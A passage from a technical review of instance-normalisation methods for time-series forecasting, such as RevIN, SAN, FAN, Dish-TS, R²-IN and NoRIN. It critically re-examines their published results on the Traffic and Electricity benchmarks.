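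FAN also lacks RevIN's guarantee that the forecast shifts with the input. If every value in the window rises by b, so does x_main, but nothing in the equations makes the separate network raise its forecast by b. FAN does not divide by the window's spread either.

With 96 past values, FAN beat SAN in 22 of the 32 comparisons that Ye and colleagues report, and lost in eight. With 336 past values, it beat SAN in 11 of the 24 comparisons by Li and colleagues.

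Some changes of level follow the clock, and the time of day then helps to predict them. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PAMod*, learn an offset and a scale for each position in a cycle, such as each hour of the day, and apply them inside the network to the normalised window. If the network is nearly linear and the adjustments are small, this is approximately

ŷ ≈ σ·f(x̃)·(1 + a(τ)) + σ·φ(τ) + μ

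where f is the network, τ the position in the cycle, and a and φ the learned adjustments. The learned values cover only shifts that repeat with the cycle, so a lasting change of level remains RevIN's job.

APT (Li et al.) replaces the fixed α and β of RevIN's affine layer with values that depend on the time of day and day of the week. It applies them before the backbone and reverses them afterwards. For a linear backbone with weights that sum to w and a bias of c, this adds (c + (w − 1)β) / α to the normalised forecast. Unlike RevIN's, this offset can vary with the hour. APT needs only 1,500 to 5,000 parameters and one to five extra training epochs. It lowered the MSE of RevIN models in 16 of 24 combinations of backbone and dataset and raised it in four.

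### When a window contains outliers

A single false reading can distort both the mean and the standard deviation. Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, replace them with the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. Their method, R²-IN, computes

x̃ = (x − median) / (1.4826·MAD)

and reverses this on the forecast. The constant makes the divisor match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

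If a fault changes the last of the five readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 to 112, the mean rises from 10 to 30 and the standard deviation from 1.4 to 41. RevIN then normalises the four good readings to between −0.54 and −0.46, and turns a backbone output of zero into a forecast of 30. R²-IN uses the median and MAD, which stay at 10 and 1, so it gives the good readings the same values as without the fault and turns an output of zero into a forecast of 10. However, the false reading remains in the input with a normalised value of 69, so a backbone that puts weight on the latest reading will still make a bad forecast.

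Robust statistics also have drawbacks. After a lasting jump from 100 to 150, the mean of a 96-value window rises gradually, while the median hardly moves until half the values are new. The mean is 119 after 36 steps and 131 after 60, while the median goes from about 100 to about 150 between those two points. The median is also a poor centre for minimising squared error when the window is skewed. For the values 1, 1, 1, 2, 10, the median is 1, but the constant with the lowest MSE is the mean, 3. If more than half the values are equal, as in a run of zeros, the median absolute deviation (MAD) is zero.

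Fu and Yang tested R²-IN with DLinear. On Electricity, the dataset where RevIN failed badly, R²-IN performed about as well as DLinear without normalisation, with an MSE of 12.9 against 13.3 at 96 steps. On ETTh2 and Exchange, R²-IN and RevIN each had the lower MSE in four of eight settings, and the gap never exceeded about 6 per cent.

The Electricity result probably reflects the data preparation more than electricity use. An MSE of 13 is nearly a hundred times the 0.14 that Liu and her co-authors report for DLinear on their version of the data. The MAE is only 0.40, so a few enormous errors must dominate the MSE. Likewise, RevIN raised the MSE by 683 per cent but only doubled the MAE.

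A corrected version, R²-IN+, replaces the constant 1.4826 with the ratio of the standard deviation to the MAD in each window. Multiplying that ratio by the MAD gives back the standard deviation, so unless the MAD is zero, R²-IN+ denormalises with the median and the non-robust standard deviation. Its error on Electricity was still close to that of R²-IN, which suggests that the distorted mean contributed more to the error than the distorted standard deviation.

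### When the data are skewed or heavy-tailed

Shifting and rescaling a window cannot change its skewness or the relative size of its extremes. Zhang and Xiao's NoRIN therefore uses a curve:

z = ε + δ·arcsinh((x − λ) / ξ)

x = λ + ξ·sinh((z − ε) / δ)

λ and ξ are the window's median and MAD. The function arcsinh is almost straight near zero and grows like a logarithm for large values. With δ = 1 and ε = 0, the four good readings in the faulty window become −1.44, −0.88, 0 and 0.88, and the reading of 112 becomes 5.3. The backbone now receives a large value but no longer an overwhelming one.

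The reverse step magnifies errors in extreme forecasts. An error of 0.1 in the backbone's output changes a forecast near the median by 0.1 MAD and one near 112 by about 10 MAD.

Zhang and Xiao first tried to train δ and ε together with the backbone. They report that within a few epochs both drifted towards values where the transform is nearly linear, so NoRIN behaved like RevIN. They attribute this to the backbone adjusting its weights to compensate for any change in the shape parameters, so that changing them barely affects the loss. They therefore choose δ and ε by their 60-trial search on validation error and keep them fixed.

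However, the formula does not support the claim about linearity. Since λ and ξ come from the window, δ and ε only stretch and shift the output of arcsinh. A larger δ makes z larger but leaves the curve equally bent, and the curve approaches a straight line only if ξ grows along with δ. δ and ε act like RevIN's affine layer, and for a linear backbone with a bias they do not change the set of possible forecasts. This would explain why the loss is so flat, but not why training would turn NoRIN into RevIN. The published tables give results only for fixed shape parameters, so they contain no evidence of that drift towards RevIN.

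The same algebra raises doubts about the source of NoRIN's gains. With Informer on ETTh1, NoRIN's MSE was 0.490 at δ = 1 and ε = 0, close to RevIN's 0.494, and fell to 0.430 after the search. Both NoRIN runs use the same curve, so the improvement came from the scale and offset of the inputs, which affect how well the network trains. A fair test would give RevIN a tuned scale and offset as well.

NoRIN had a lower MSE than RevIN in 83 of 90 settings. On ETTh1 at 96 steps it cut the error by 12 to 16 per cent for Informer, TimesNet and FEDformer, but by about 1 per cent for PatchTST, iTransformer and DLinear.

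### The backbone matters as much as the data

A table of symptoms and remedies assumes that the data determine the best method. Li and his co-authors tested five options (no normalisation, RevIN, Dish-TS, SAN and FAN) under one protocol, with four backbones and six datasets. The next table counts the datasets on which each method had the lowest average MSE, leaving out the runs with APT:

| Backbone | RevIN | SAN | FAN |
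|---|---|---|---|
| CATS (a recent attention model) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| iTransformer | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| SparseTSF | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Informer | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The best method varied much more clearly with the backbone than with the dataset, though some of the margins are tiny. RevIN was best on every dataset with CATS and on none with Informer. Dish-TS never came first, and neither did using no normalisation.

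### A rule that chose the wrong method

Fu and Yang also tried to select a method from measurements of the data. Their adaptive model, A-IN, calculates a dataset's change-point risk, the share of windows in which an algorithm detects an abrupt change in the window's last quarter. A-IN uses RevIN for the whole dataset if the risk is at or above a threshold, such as 0.5, and R²-IN+ otherwise. They reasoned that the mean reacts sooner than the median after a recent change, which is true during the first half of the transition.

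A-IN chose RevIN for Electricity because the dataset had the highest possible risk, 1.0, and it failed there. Fu and Yang report average ranks of 2.08 for R²-IN, 2.80 for R²-IN+ and 4.17 for A-IN, where 1 is best. Their final results table covers ETTh2, Exchange and Electricity at four horizons, and ranking its five models by MSE gives averages of 2.25 for R²-IN, 3.29 for A-IN and 3.38 for plain RevIN. A-IN was clearly worse than R²-IN but no worse than always using RevIN.

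Change-point risk is an unreliable measurement because it depends on the window's span as well as on the series. ETTh1 and ETTm1 record the same transformer hourly and every 15 minutes, so a window of 336 values covers 14 days in ETTh1 and three and a half in ETTm1. Their risks are 0.16 and 0.90, and with a threshold of 0.5 the rule would choose R²-IN+ for one and RevIN for the other.

The results also vary a great deal between runs. On Electricity, A-IN is the same as RevIN, but the MSE at 96 steps is 104 for RevIN and 128 or 195 for A-IN, depending on the table. All three are far above 13, so the failure is real, but smaller differences on this dataset are not reliable.

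Fu and Yang then reversed the rule, so that a high risk led to R²-IN+. This gave the lowest error of four options on a random subset of the Electricity test data (47.5, against 53.9 for R²-IN and 56.7 for RevIN). But they fixed the choice in advance for that one dataset, so the experiment only compared R²-IN+ with the other three options. On the full test data at the same horizon, R²-IN+ was slightly worse than R²-IN.

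Their final advice is to use a robust method when the average ratio of standard deviation to MAD exceeds 1,000, or when the change-point risk is at least 0.75. This rule came from the same experiments and has not been tested on new data. It already fits poorly on ETTh2, where the ratio is 191 million but RevIN beat R²-IN at three of the four horizons. Ratios that large almost certainly come from windows with a MAD near zero, such as those with long runs of equal values, rather than from extreme readings.

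The experiment shows that a plausible rule can choose the worst option on the dataset where the choice matters most. It is weak evidence against selection by rule in general, because it tested one rule on one backbone and three datasets, and nearly all of the damage came from one dataset. A-IN also chose once per dataset, so the experiment did not test methods that choose for each window.

Comparing validation errors is a safer way to choose, because it takes the backbone into account. One can train the chosen backbone with RevIN and with one or two methods that match the symptom, using several seeds and, if possible, several successive validation periods. The measurements still help to decide which methods to try and to find faulty data, which is better repaired before the comparison.

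| Symptom in the data | Method | Extra cost compared with RevIN | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of level or scale, with no other clear symptom | RevIN | none | strong |
| Windows of the same shape lead to different futures at different levels | α-RevIN | one setting to tune | weak: one seed, clear gains on a few datasets |
| The same, with a transformer backbone | Non-stationary Transformer | two small networks | weak: about equal to RevIN |
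| Level or spread changes within the window or by the horizon | SAN | networks for the statistics, slice length, two-stage training | moderate: large gains at first, mixed in reruns |
| Level drifts steadily along the horizon | adaptive RevIN from *FreqLite* | three numbers per forecast step and a gate | weak: small gain on one real dataset |
| Cycles change in strength or length | FAN | a small forecasting network, K to set | moderate for older backbones, weak for recent ones |
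| Shifts repeat with the clock or calendar | APT or PAMod | timestamps or cycle length, a small module | moderate for APT: helped RevIN in 16 of 24 cases |
| Isolated false readings | R²-IN | almost none | weak: one backbone, one dataset with a large effect |
| Heavy tails or skewness | NoRIN | 60 search trials per configuration | unclear: frequent gains, but RevIN had no comparable tuning |

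## Checking the gain on road traffic data

RevIN assumes that the level of the lookback window will last. This helps the forecast after a lasting change in level, but it also extends every temporary change into the forecast. On the Traffic data, where lasting changes are small, the assumption often hurts the forecast more than it helps.

### Standard normalisation against RevIN

Berthelier and colleagues ran their ablation on Traffic with PatchTST and DLinear. The table gives the MSE for the training sensors at later dates. The RevIN columns show results without the affine layer, and "standard" means normalising all sensors with a single mean and standard deviation.

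| Hours in → out | PatchTST, standard | PatchTST, RevIN | DLinear, standard | DLinear, RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 → 24 | 6.96 | 8.10 | 11.59 | 13.28 |
| 504 → 24 | 6.44 | 7.52 | 9.06 | 10.51 |
| 504 → 168 | 7.10 | 8.39 | 7.96 | 9.43 |
| 504 → 504 | 7.17 | 8.49 | 8.01 | 9.50 |

RevIN's error is 15 to 19 per cent higher than standard normalisation's in all eight comparisons. Computing the loss in normalised space changes RevIN's figures by no more than 1.5 per cent. The unit of these errors is unclear. On raw occupancy fractions, even a constant forecast of zero would have an MSE below 1, so the values must include some scaling factor. This factor cancels in the ratios, so only the ratios are worth interpreting.

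The ranking is the same on sensors absent from the training data, where RevIN's error is 10 to 12 per cent higher at the 24-hour horizon and 18 to 19 per cent higher at the two longer ones. At 24 hours, RevIN's disadvantage is smaller on these new roads than on the roads used in training, as one would expect of a method that adapts to each series. The results at the two longer horizons come from a single random seed, but chance is an unlikely explanation because two very different backbones show the same pattern.

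### Why the level may be worth keeping

Berthelier and colleagues blame the result on the distance between the training and test distributions, which is larger after instance normalisation, but that distance depends on the units of the data. A better explanation starts with how little the level of the series drifts.

Zhao and colleagues left Traffic out of their experiments because they considered its drift moderate, though they did not say it had none. In their plot, the other series rise and fall with the target sensor throughout.

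Liu and colleagues ran the augmented Dickey–Fuller test on nine datasets. The test checks whether a series wanders like a random walk or keeps returning to its mean, and a more negative score is stronger evidence of returning. Traffic scored −15.02, second only to Weather, while Electricity scored −8.44 and Exchange −1.90. The score also depends on the length and frequency of the record. Data from the same electrical transformer scored −5.91 with hourly readings and −14.98 with readings every 15 minutes. But Traffic and Electricity are both hourly, and Traffic is the shorter record, so neither length nor frequency can explain why Traffic looks more stationary than Electricity.

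Ye and colleagues compared the means of different sections of each dataset and found a variation of 0.068 for Traffic, against 0.242 for Electricity and 3.839 for ETTh1. They also measured how much the strength of the cycles varies from window to window. Traffic had the highest value of the eight datasets, nearly four times the next highest. Some of this variation must come from the weekly cycle, because only some of their 96-hour windows include a weekend.

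A small calculation shows when a steady level makes RevIN do more harm than good. Let m be a sensor's mean during training and d the lasting change since then. The mean of the current window is m + d + e, where e is a temporary deviation caused, for example, by a holiday week or bad weather. Far enough ahead, e has faded and the true level is m + d.

Suppose a linear model's weights sum to w, and the deviation covers the whole window evenly. Its forecast level is m + w(d + e). If e averages zero and its square averages v, the squared error in the level averages

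(1 − w)²·d² + w²·v

RevIN fixes w at 1, so its error is v. A model that ignores the window's level has w = 0 and an error of d². RevIN is therefore better only if the lasting change is larger than the typical temporary one.

If a road has a mean occupancy of 6 per cent, its weekly means typically deviate by 0.5 points, and its level has risen by 0.2 points since training, RevIN's squared error in the level is 0.25. The squared error is 0.04 for a model that ignores the level and 0.07 for a model with w = 0.5. If the level had instead fallen by 3 points, RevIN's squared error would still be 0.25, but that of the model that ignores the level would be 9.

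A temporary deviation has not yet faded in the next few hours, so RevIN does little harm over that period by assuming that it will last. RevIN's disadvantage should therefore grow with the forecast horizon, but it grows only slightly. With 504 hours of input, PatchTST's error is 17 per cent higher with RevIN at a horizon of 24 hours and 18 per cent higher at 504 hours. The large gap at 24 hours needs another explanation.

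The absolute level may help PatchTST identify the kind of road. A sensor at 30 per cent occupancy is probably in a traffic jam and one at 3 per cent is not, but their windows can look the same after instance normalisation. This would also explain why the advantage carries over to new sensors, since a jam looks much the same on any road.

DLinear can't use the level in that way because it is linear, and its results suggest that some of RevIN's disadvantage may come from training rather than from the missing level. Standard normalisation subtracts one constant from all the data and divides by another, which does not change the forecasts that a linear model with a bias can produce. DLinear should therefore reach the same error with or without it, if training finds the best weights. In the ablation, its error was 20 to 44 per cent higher without normalisation, for example 16.69 against 11.59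 at 168 → 24, so training must have stopped short of the best weights in at least one of the two cases.

### Results with 96 past hours

Three other studies tested normalisation methods on Traffic. All three first standardise the data using training-period statistics, apparently for each sensor separately, so their baseline without window normalisation already includes a form of standard normalisation. Each MSE below is an average over four forecast horizons from 96 to 720 hours, with 96 past hours as input. The backbone in the last row is a small fully connected network that all sensors share.

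| Study | Backbone | No window normalisation | RevIN | Dish-TS | SAN | FAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | FEDformer | 0.609 | 0.647 | 0.652 | 0.572 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Autoformer | 0.649 | 0.666 | 0.677 | 0.594 | – |
| Ye and colleagues | DLinear | 0.586 | 0.652 | 0.591 | 0.514 | 0.432 |
| Ye and colleagues | FEDformer | 0.431 | 0.424 | 0.433 | 0.395 | 0.408 |
| Ye and colleagues | Informer | 0.611 | 0.894 | 0.446 | 0.515 | 0.400 |
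| Ye and colleagues | SCINet | 0.466 | 0.442 | 0.489 | 0.431 | 0.419 |
| Yu and colleagues | shared network | 0.520 | 0.474 | – | – | – |

Only rows from the same study are comparable. FEDformer without window normalisation has an MSE of 0.609 in one study and 0.431 in another, which is a larger gap than most of the gaps between methods. Liu and colleagues test on the last 20 per cent of the data, which starts in August 2016, while Ye and colleagues test on the last 10 per cent, which starts in the second half of October.

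RevIN raises the MSE in four of the seven rows and lowers it in three. In the two rows from Liu and colleagues, it raises the MSE by 6 and 3 per cent but lowers the MAE, from 0.378 to 0.362 for FEDformer and from 0.402 to 0.371 for Autoformer. So RevIN reduced the average error but made the large errors worse. That would fit the calculation above if most weeks are ordinary and the forecast level is far off in a few unusual ones. RevIN also does worse at longer horizons for Autoformer, lowering the MSE by 2 per cent at 96 hours but raising it by 7 per cent at 720.

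Yu and colleagues report that RevIN did 9 per cent better than no window normalisation, whereas Berthelier and colleagues found it did worse. Partial removal gave 0.472 with α = 0.99, almost the same as RevIN, and 0.481 with α = 0.95. These figures come from one seed, but differences in how the two studies scale the data probably explain more of the conflict.

Scaling each sensor separately already removes the differences between busy and quiet roads, so RevIN has less information left to discard. It also gives every sensor a similar weight in the MSE, whereas with one standard deviation for all sensors, roads with large swings in occupancy dominate. RevIN could increase the error on busy roads and reduce it on quiet ones, in which case both studies would be right. Reporting the error by sensor, in the original units, would show whether it does.

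Fan and colleagues did not test Dish-TS on traffic data, so the evidence comes from these later runs. Dish-TS beats the plain backbone only with Informer, cutting the error by 27 per cent. In the other five rows it is between 0.5 and 7 per cent worse. It fails less badly here than on ETTh2 or Exchange, which makes sense if its failures come from forecasting the level of series that drift strongly. It beats RevIN with DLinear and Informer but is worse in the other four rows.

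### The weekly cycle as apparent drift

SAN and FAN beat the plain backbone in every row where the studies tested them. The 96-hour window suggests a simpler reason than better handling of drift.

Suppose a road has a mean occupancy of 7 per cent on weekdays and 4 per cent at weekends. A window from Monday to Thursday has a mean of 7 per cent, and the next four days have a mean of 5.5. A window from Thursday to Sunday has a mean of 5.5 per cent, and the next four days have a mean of 7. RevIN's starting level is 1.5 percentage points too high in the first case and 1.5 too low in the second, although the road's weekly pattern has not changed. The backbone has to learn the correction from the shape of the window. SAN uses one-day slices on Traffic, so its statistics network receives four daily means and can learn that two low days usually come before a return to the weekday level.

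A longer input window makes most of this unnecessary. Liu and colleagues gave DLinear 336 past hours, or two full weeks. Its average MSE was 0.435 without window normalisation and 0.440 with SAN, which made it slightly worse at every horizon. Yu and colleagues list an MSE of 0.625 for DLinear with 96 past hours, over the same horizons and with the same division of the data. Lengthening the input cut the error by about 30 per cent, while the best normalisation method in Liu and colleagues' experiments cut it by less than 10 per cent on any backbone with the short window.

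FAN's results are consistent with this. Ye and colleagues also tested a version that chooses the frequencies once for the whole dataset and removes them from every window. With SCINet, its average MSE was 0.467, compared with 0.466 for SCINet alone and 0.419 when the frequencies were chosen for each window. The dominant frequencies of a 96-hour window depend on which days it contains, so a fixed choice cannot suit both a window of weekdays and one that includes a weekend.

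Some published gains are also less certain than the averages suggest. In Ye and colleagues' table, plain DLinear has an MSE of 0.804 at 168 hours, against 0.504 at both 96 and 336 hours. The 168-hour result probably comes from a failed run, and it inflates FAN's advantage over DLinear. When Liu and colleagues forecast one sensor alone, SAN reduced the MSE in 13 of 16 cases but raised it from 0.126 to 0.228 for DLinear at 336 hours, and from 0.300 to 0.477 for FEDformer at 720 hours.

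For Traffic, the first step is to use a window of at least 168 hours. After that, standard normalisation for each sensor is a strong alternative to RevIN, and the choice between them should depend on validation error.

### Lockdowns and new roads

The Traffic data end in December 2016, so they contain no lockdown or other break on that scale. Good accuracy on this dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a method would perform during such a break.

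*Traffic Forecasting on Traffic Moving Snippets* (2021) uses training data from 2019 and test data from 2020, when the pandemic had changed how much people drove. One of its baselines has no neural network. It starts from the average traffic for the same city, weekday and time of day, on the reasoning that traffic is highly regular most of the time. It then adds a shift derived from the previous hour's traffic.

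Like RevIN, this baseline takes the level from recent data and the daily pattern from the training period, but it uses a different amount of recent data. With a one-hour window, the forecast adjusts to a lockdown almost at once, but it also shifts after a single accident. In the calculation above, a shorter window adapts faster to d but has a larger v.

RevIN with a 168-hour window takes a week to adjust. If a lockdown cuts a road's mean occupancy from 6 to 3 per cent overnight, the window mean that RevIN uses is still 4.5 per cent after three and a half days, 50 per cent above the new mean. The window's standard deviation is also wrong, because the window includes the drop.

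Even after that week, RevIN cannot correct the change in the daily pattern, because the morning peak shrinks more than midday traffic does when many commuters stay at home.

New roads and changing networks also cause a failure that involves several sensors at once. In *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built benchmarks for traffic conditions outside the training data and found that leading models lost a good deal of accuracy on them. These models use links between sensors, and the researchers attribute the loss to spatial relationships that were absent from the training data. To address this, they train a set of graph generators, which the model combines at test time into a network of links that fits the new conditions.

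RevIN normalises each sensor separately, so it can correct only part of such a change. Suppose a bypass takes 40 per cent of the traffic from an old road at all hours. The old road's readings fall to 0.6 times their previous level, and RevIN cancels that factor once the window contains only new readings. But the old road's morning queue may also have stopped spilling back to the junction before it. A backbone that learned to forecast the junction from the queue will then make errors that rescaling either series cannot remove. PatchTST forecasts each sensor from its own past, so it avoids this error, but it also could not use the link between the queue and the junction before the bypass opened.

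The two works show what can go wrong, but they are not evidence for RevIN or Dish-TS. *Traffic Moving Snippets* appeared before both methods' papers, and Wang and colleagues changed how the model connects the roads, not how it scales their data. A road operator can still estimate the trade-off from past records. The spread of a sensor's weekly means around its yearly mean gives v, and the change in the yearly mean gives d. Where v is larger than d², as it seems to be on most of the Traffic sensors, RevIN mainly protects against a break that has not happened yet.

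## Checking the gain on electricity data

In published tests on the Electricity data, RevIN's effect ranges from cutting the error by more than half to raising it almost eightfold. The two extremes come from Berthelier and colleagues and from Fu and Yang, who prepared the data very differently.

| Study | Backbone | Past values → horizon | No window normalisation | RevIN | Variant of RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
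| Berthelier and colleagues | PatchTST | 168 → 24 | 20.56 | 8.52 | 4.91 |
| Fu and Yang | DLinear | 336 → 96 | 13.28 | 104.02 | 12.92 |

In the first row, the baseline uses standard normalisation and the variant computes the training loss in normalised space. The variant in the second row is R²-IN, which uses the median and MAD instead of the mean and standard deviation. The two studies measure MSE in different units, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

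### Large and small clients

The gain in the first row depends on the backbone and even more on the clients. The next table gives more MSEs from that study. Known clients appear in the training data and are tested on later dates, while new clients don't appear in it at all.

| Backbone, hours in → out | Clients | None | Standard | RevIN | RevIN, normalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, 168 → 24 | known | 349.83 | 20.56 | 8.52 | 4.91 |
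| PatchTST, 504 → 504 | known | 358.70 | 33.18 | 16.70 | 12.54 |
| DLinear, 504 → 24 | known | 20.92 | 18.55 | 17.00 | 11.18 |
| DLinear, 504 → 504 | known | 23.06 | 20.34 | 21.09 | 14.54 |
| PatchTST, 168 → 24 | new | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| DLinear, 504 → 24 | new | 1.70 | 12.44 | 1.43 | 0.96 |

For known clients, RevIN at least halves PatchTST's error in nearly every setting. With DLinear and 504 past hours, it lowers the error by 8 per cent at the 24-hour horizon and raises it by 2 and 4 per cent at the two longer ones. Computing the loss in normalised space cuts RevIN's error by a further 25 to 51 per cent for both backbones in every setting. Berthelier and colleagues did not try a similar reweighting with standard normalisation, so part of the fall from 20.56 to 4.91 may be achievable without RevIN.

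The gain is much larger on new clients, where PatchTST's error is 25 times as high with standard normalisation as with RevIN. But DLinear has a much lower error on these clients with no normalisation than with standard normalisation, which suggests that the shared mean and standard deviation cause the high error.

Suppose the mean over all clients is 2,500 kWh and a linear model's weights sum to 0.98. For a small client that steadily uses 100 kWh, the model without normalisation forecasts 98, which is 2 too low. With standard normalisation, the model shrinks the client's distance from the shared mean instead, and forecasts

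2,500 + 0.98 × (100 − 2,500) = 148

which is almost 50 per cent too high. A bias term could cancel this error, but large clients dominate the training loss, so the model has little reason to learn the right bias for small ones. Under RevIN the forecast is 100, because the window supplies its own mean.

Most of this gain comes from differences in size between clients, not from drift. Scaling each client by its own training mean and standard deviation would remove many of these differences, but a new client has no training data. A supplier that signs up new clients every month therefore has a good reason to use RevIN even if its existing clients' consumption never drifts.

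### A flat week followed by a jump

Periods when a client uses almost no electricity cause a second difficulty. Suppose a meter reads 0 for a week, except for one hourly reading of 1 kWh. The 168 values have a mean of 0.006 kWh and a standard deviation of 0.077 kWh. The client then opens for business and uses 50 kWh an hour.

The normalised input causes no trouble. Its largest value is (1 − 0.006) / 0.077 = 12.9, and no value in a window of length L can ever lie more than √(L − 1) standard deviations from the window's mean. The horizon has no such limit. Its normalised value is

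(50 − 0.006) / 0.077 ≈ 650

and a forecast near zero has a squared error of about 420,000 in normalised space. If an ordinary client has a standard deviation of 100 kWh and the model misses by 30 kWh, the squared error in normalised space is 0.09. One hour at the newly opened client therefore weighs as much in the training loss as 4.7 million ordinary hours.

In the original units the two squared errors are 2,500 and 900, so the error at the jump is ordinary. No other method would have done much better, because the flat week contains no sign that the client will open. A near-zero standard deviation is therefore a serious danger when the loss is computed in normalised space, but with a loss in the original units it mainly makes RevIN forecast that the client stays closed.

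Berthelier and colleagues remove constant windows partly because, they argue, no model can predict a switch from constant to changing readings, and they report better results after the cleaning. But their test set then leaves out the hours when a dormant client starts up, which a supplier still has to forecast.

The cleaning seems to have worked. With 504 past hours and no normalisation, DLinear has a normalised error of 0.60 to 0.79 for known clients, close to RevIN's 0.54 to 0.72. If one forecast in a million had missed by as much as the one in the example, the average error would have been 0.4 higher.

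The same study's normalised errors of hundreds of billions for standard normalisation on Electricity therefore probably have another cause. A scaling mistake is likely, because the normalised errors on Traffic are 0.00 with standard normalisation and about 0.3 with RevIN, although the two methods' ordinary MSEs on that dataset differ by only about 15 per cent.

### What lies behind the error of 104

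Fu and Yang do not describe any cleaning or scaling. They cite Trindade's original file, which has 370 clients with 140,256 quarter-hour readings each, and label the dataset 2011–2014. The usual benchmark version is smaller. According to the documentation of torch_timeseries, a library that distributes it, this version omits all of 2011 because some clients have readings of zero, keeps 321 clients and uses hourly values.

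Fu and Yang's survey of their datasets shows that constant windows remained in Electricity. They compute the average skewness of the windows in 11 datasets, and only Electricity's is "not a number". Skewness divides by the cube of the standard deviation, so a constant window gives zero divided by zero.

Constant readings could also explain why DLinear has an MSE of 13.28 without RevIN, when 0.14 is normal on this benchmark. The errors would run to millions in the original units, so Fu and Yang must have scaled the data somehow. Suppose they divided each client's readings by its standard deviation in the training period, and one client joined just before that period ended. It would have perhaps 10 readings of 100 among 98,000 zeros, and a standard deviation of 1. If the model's later forecasts for this client are off by 20 per cent, the squared error is nearly 400. Averaged over 370 clients,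 that client alone adds about 1 to the MSE, seven times the usual MSE for the whole dataset.

This does not explain why RevIN did so much worse than R²-IN on the same data. DLinear is linear, so dividing its input by a number and multiplying its output by the same number changes only the effect of its bias. When more than half the readings in a window are zero, the median and the MAD are both zero, and R²-IN returns almost the same forecast as DLinear alone. The published errors fit this, since the MSEs of R²-IN and DLinear alone are within 3 per cent of each other at three of the four horizons.

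RevIN behaves differently on such windows because it forces the weights on the past values to sum to 1. Suppose the meter of a dormant client records a false 1,000 for one hour. As the window slides forward, the false reading passes through all 336 positions and is multiplied by each weight once. For any given lead time, the forecasts over those 336 windows are therefore too high by 1,000 in total. DLinear can learn weights with a smaller sum when it is used without normalisation, or with R²-IN while the median is zero.

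That accounts for the direction of the gap, but its size is very unstable, as the differing results for RevIN and A-IN showed. R²-IN also did four times worse on the random subset of the test data than on the full test set, so a small number of windows determines the score.

RevIN's error also falls as the forecast horizon gets longer and the task harder, from 104 at 96 steps to 37 at 720. A longer horizon removes windows from the end of the test period, which would also remove any faulty readings that appear only in those windows.

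The experiment is good evidence against running RevIN on uncleaned meter data. It provides little evidence about electricity consumption itself, because the errors depend heavily on readings that the usual benchmark leaves out.

### Dish-TS on raw consumption

Fan and colleagues used the 321-client version but did not scale it. Their MSEs for all clients together, in units of 100 million kWh², include the following, where the lookback window and the horizon have the same length:

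| Length | Informer | Informer + Dish-TS | Autoformer | Autoformer + Dish-TS | N-BEATS | N-BEATS + Dish-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.482 | 0.036 | 0.082 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.032 |
| 96 | 1.070 | 0.084 | 0.363 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| 336 | 1.113 | 0.153 | 0.569 | 0.104 | 0.108 | 0.108 |

Dish-TS cuts Informer's error by 92 per cent at length 96 but leaves N-BEATS's error unchanged at length 336. Informer's large gain is mostly due to how badly it trains on raw consumption data, where its error is 16 times that of N-BEATS. Even with Dish-TS, Informer is less accurate than N-BEATS without it at four of the five lengths tested.

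The largest clients dominate these scores. At length 24, N-BEATS has an MSE of 4.1 million, which is a root-mean-square error of about 2,000 kWh, while its mean absolute error is 281 kWh. A method could do much worse on most of the 321 clients without visibly changing the MSE.

The comparison with RevIN on Autoformer is harder to interpret because the paper gives two sets of figures for Dish-TS. At length 336, the MSE of Dish-TS is 0.104 in the main results and 0.086 in the comparison with RevIN. RevIN's MSE is 0.109, so the advantage of Dish-TS is 5 per cent with the first figure and 21 per cent with the second. At lengths 24 and 168 the two sets differ by less, and Dish-TS leads by about 10 to 16 per cent. RevIN alone removes 81 per cent of Autoformer's error at length 336, so on unscaled data, using either method matters far more than which one is used.

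When Fan and colleagues forecast one series at a time, the figures agree, and Dish-TS beats RevIN by 4, 25 and 21 per cent at lengths 24, 96 and 168. In this setting, the gain also depends heavily on input length. For a horizon of 48 hours, Dish-TS improves N-BEATS by 1 per cent with 48 past hours, by about 43 per cent with 144 or 192, and by 20 per cent with 240. A two-day window can't contain both a working day and a whole weekend, so it gives HoriConet little information for forecasting a change of level.

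Like RevIN, Dish-TS computes a level and scale of zero for a window of zeros, but it can handle other constant windows differently. If a client uses a constant 100 kWh and BackConet's weights sum to 0.98, the level is 98 and the scale is 2, so the backbone receives a row of ones. This avoids dividing by almost zero, but the scale of 2 comes from an error in the learned weights and does not measure how much the client's consumption varies.

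### Results on scaled data

The remaining studies use the same set-up as on Traffic. They scale the data first, take the past 96 hours as input and average the MSE over four horizons.

| Study | Backbone | Backbone alone | RevIN | Dish-TS | SAN | FAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | DLinear | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.201 | 0.200 | 0.193 |
| Ye and colleagues | FEDformer | 0.195 | 0.180 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.164 |
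| Ye and colleagues | Informer | 0.283 | 0.190 | 0.219 | 0.191 | 0.167 |
| Ye and colleagues | SCINet | 0.210 | 0.164 | 0.207 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
| Yu and colleagues | shared network | 0.193 | 0.194 | – | – | – |

RevIN lowers the error by a third for Informer and by about a fifth for SCINet, but makes almost no difference to DLinear or the shared network. The shared network result is more informative about drift, because Yu and colleagues had already removed the differences in size between clients, which left RevIN nothing to gain. Leaving 1 per cent of the level and spread in the window (α = 0.99) gave an error of 0.187, about 4 per cent lower than RevIN's, and α = 0.95 gave 0.189. These results come from one random seed, and the mean absolute errors of RevIN and α = 0.99 are practically equal.

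Dish-TS does not fail as badly on scaled Electricity data as it does on ETTh2. Ye and colleagues find that it matches RevIN with FEDformer and does slightly better with DLinear, but is 15 per cent worse with Informer and 26 per cent worse with SCINet.

FAN has the lowest error with three backbones, and RevIN has the lowest with SCINet. On this dataset, FAN's separate network forecasts 3 of the 49 frequencies in a 96-hour window, compared with 30 on Traffic, so the backbone still forecasts the other 46. Choosing the 3 frequencies separately for each window still matters. With SCINet, a version that fixed them for the whole dataset had an average MSE of 0.216, worse than SCINet alone.

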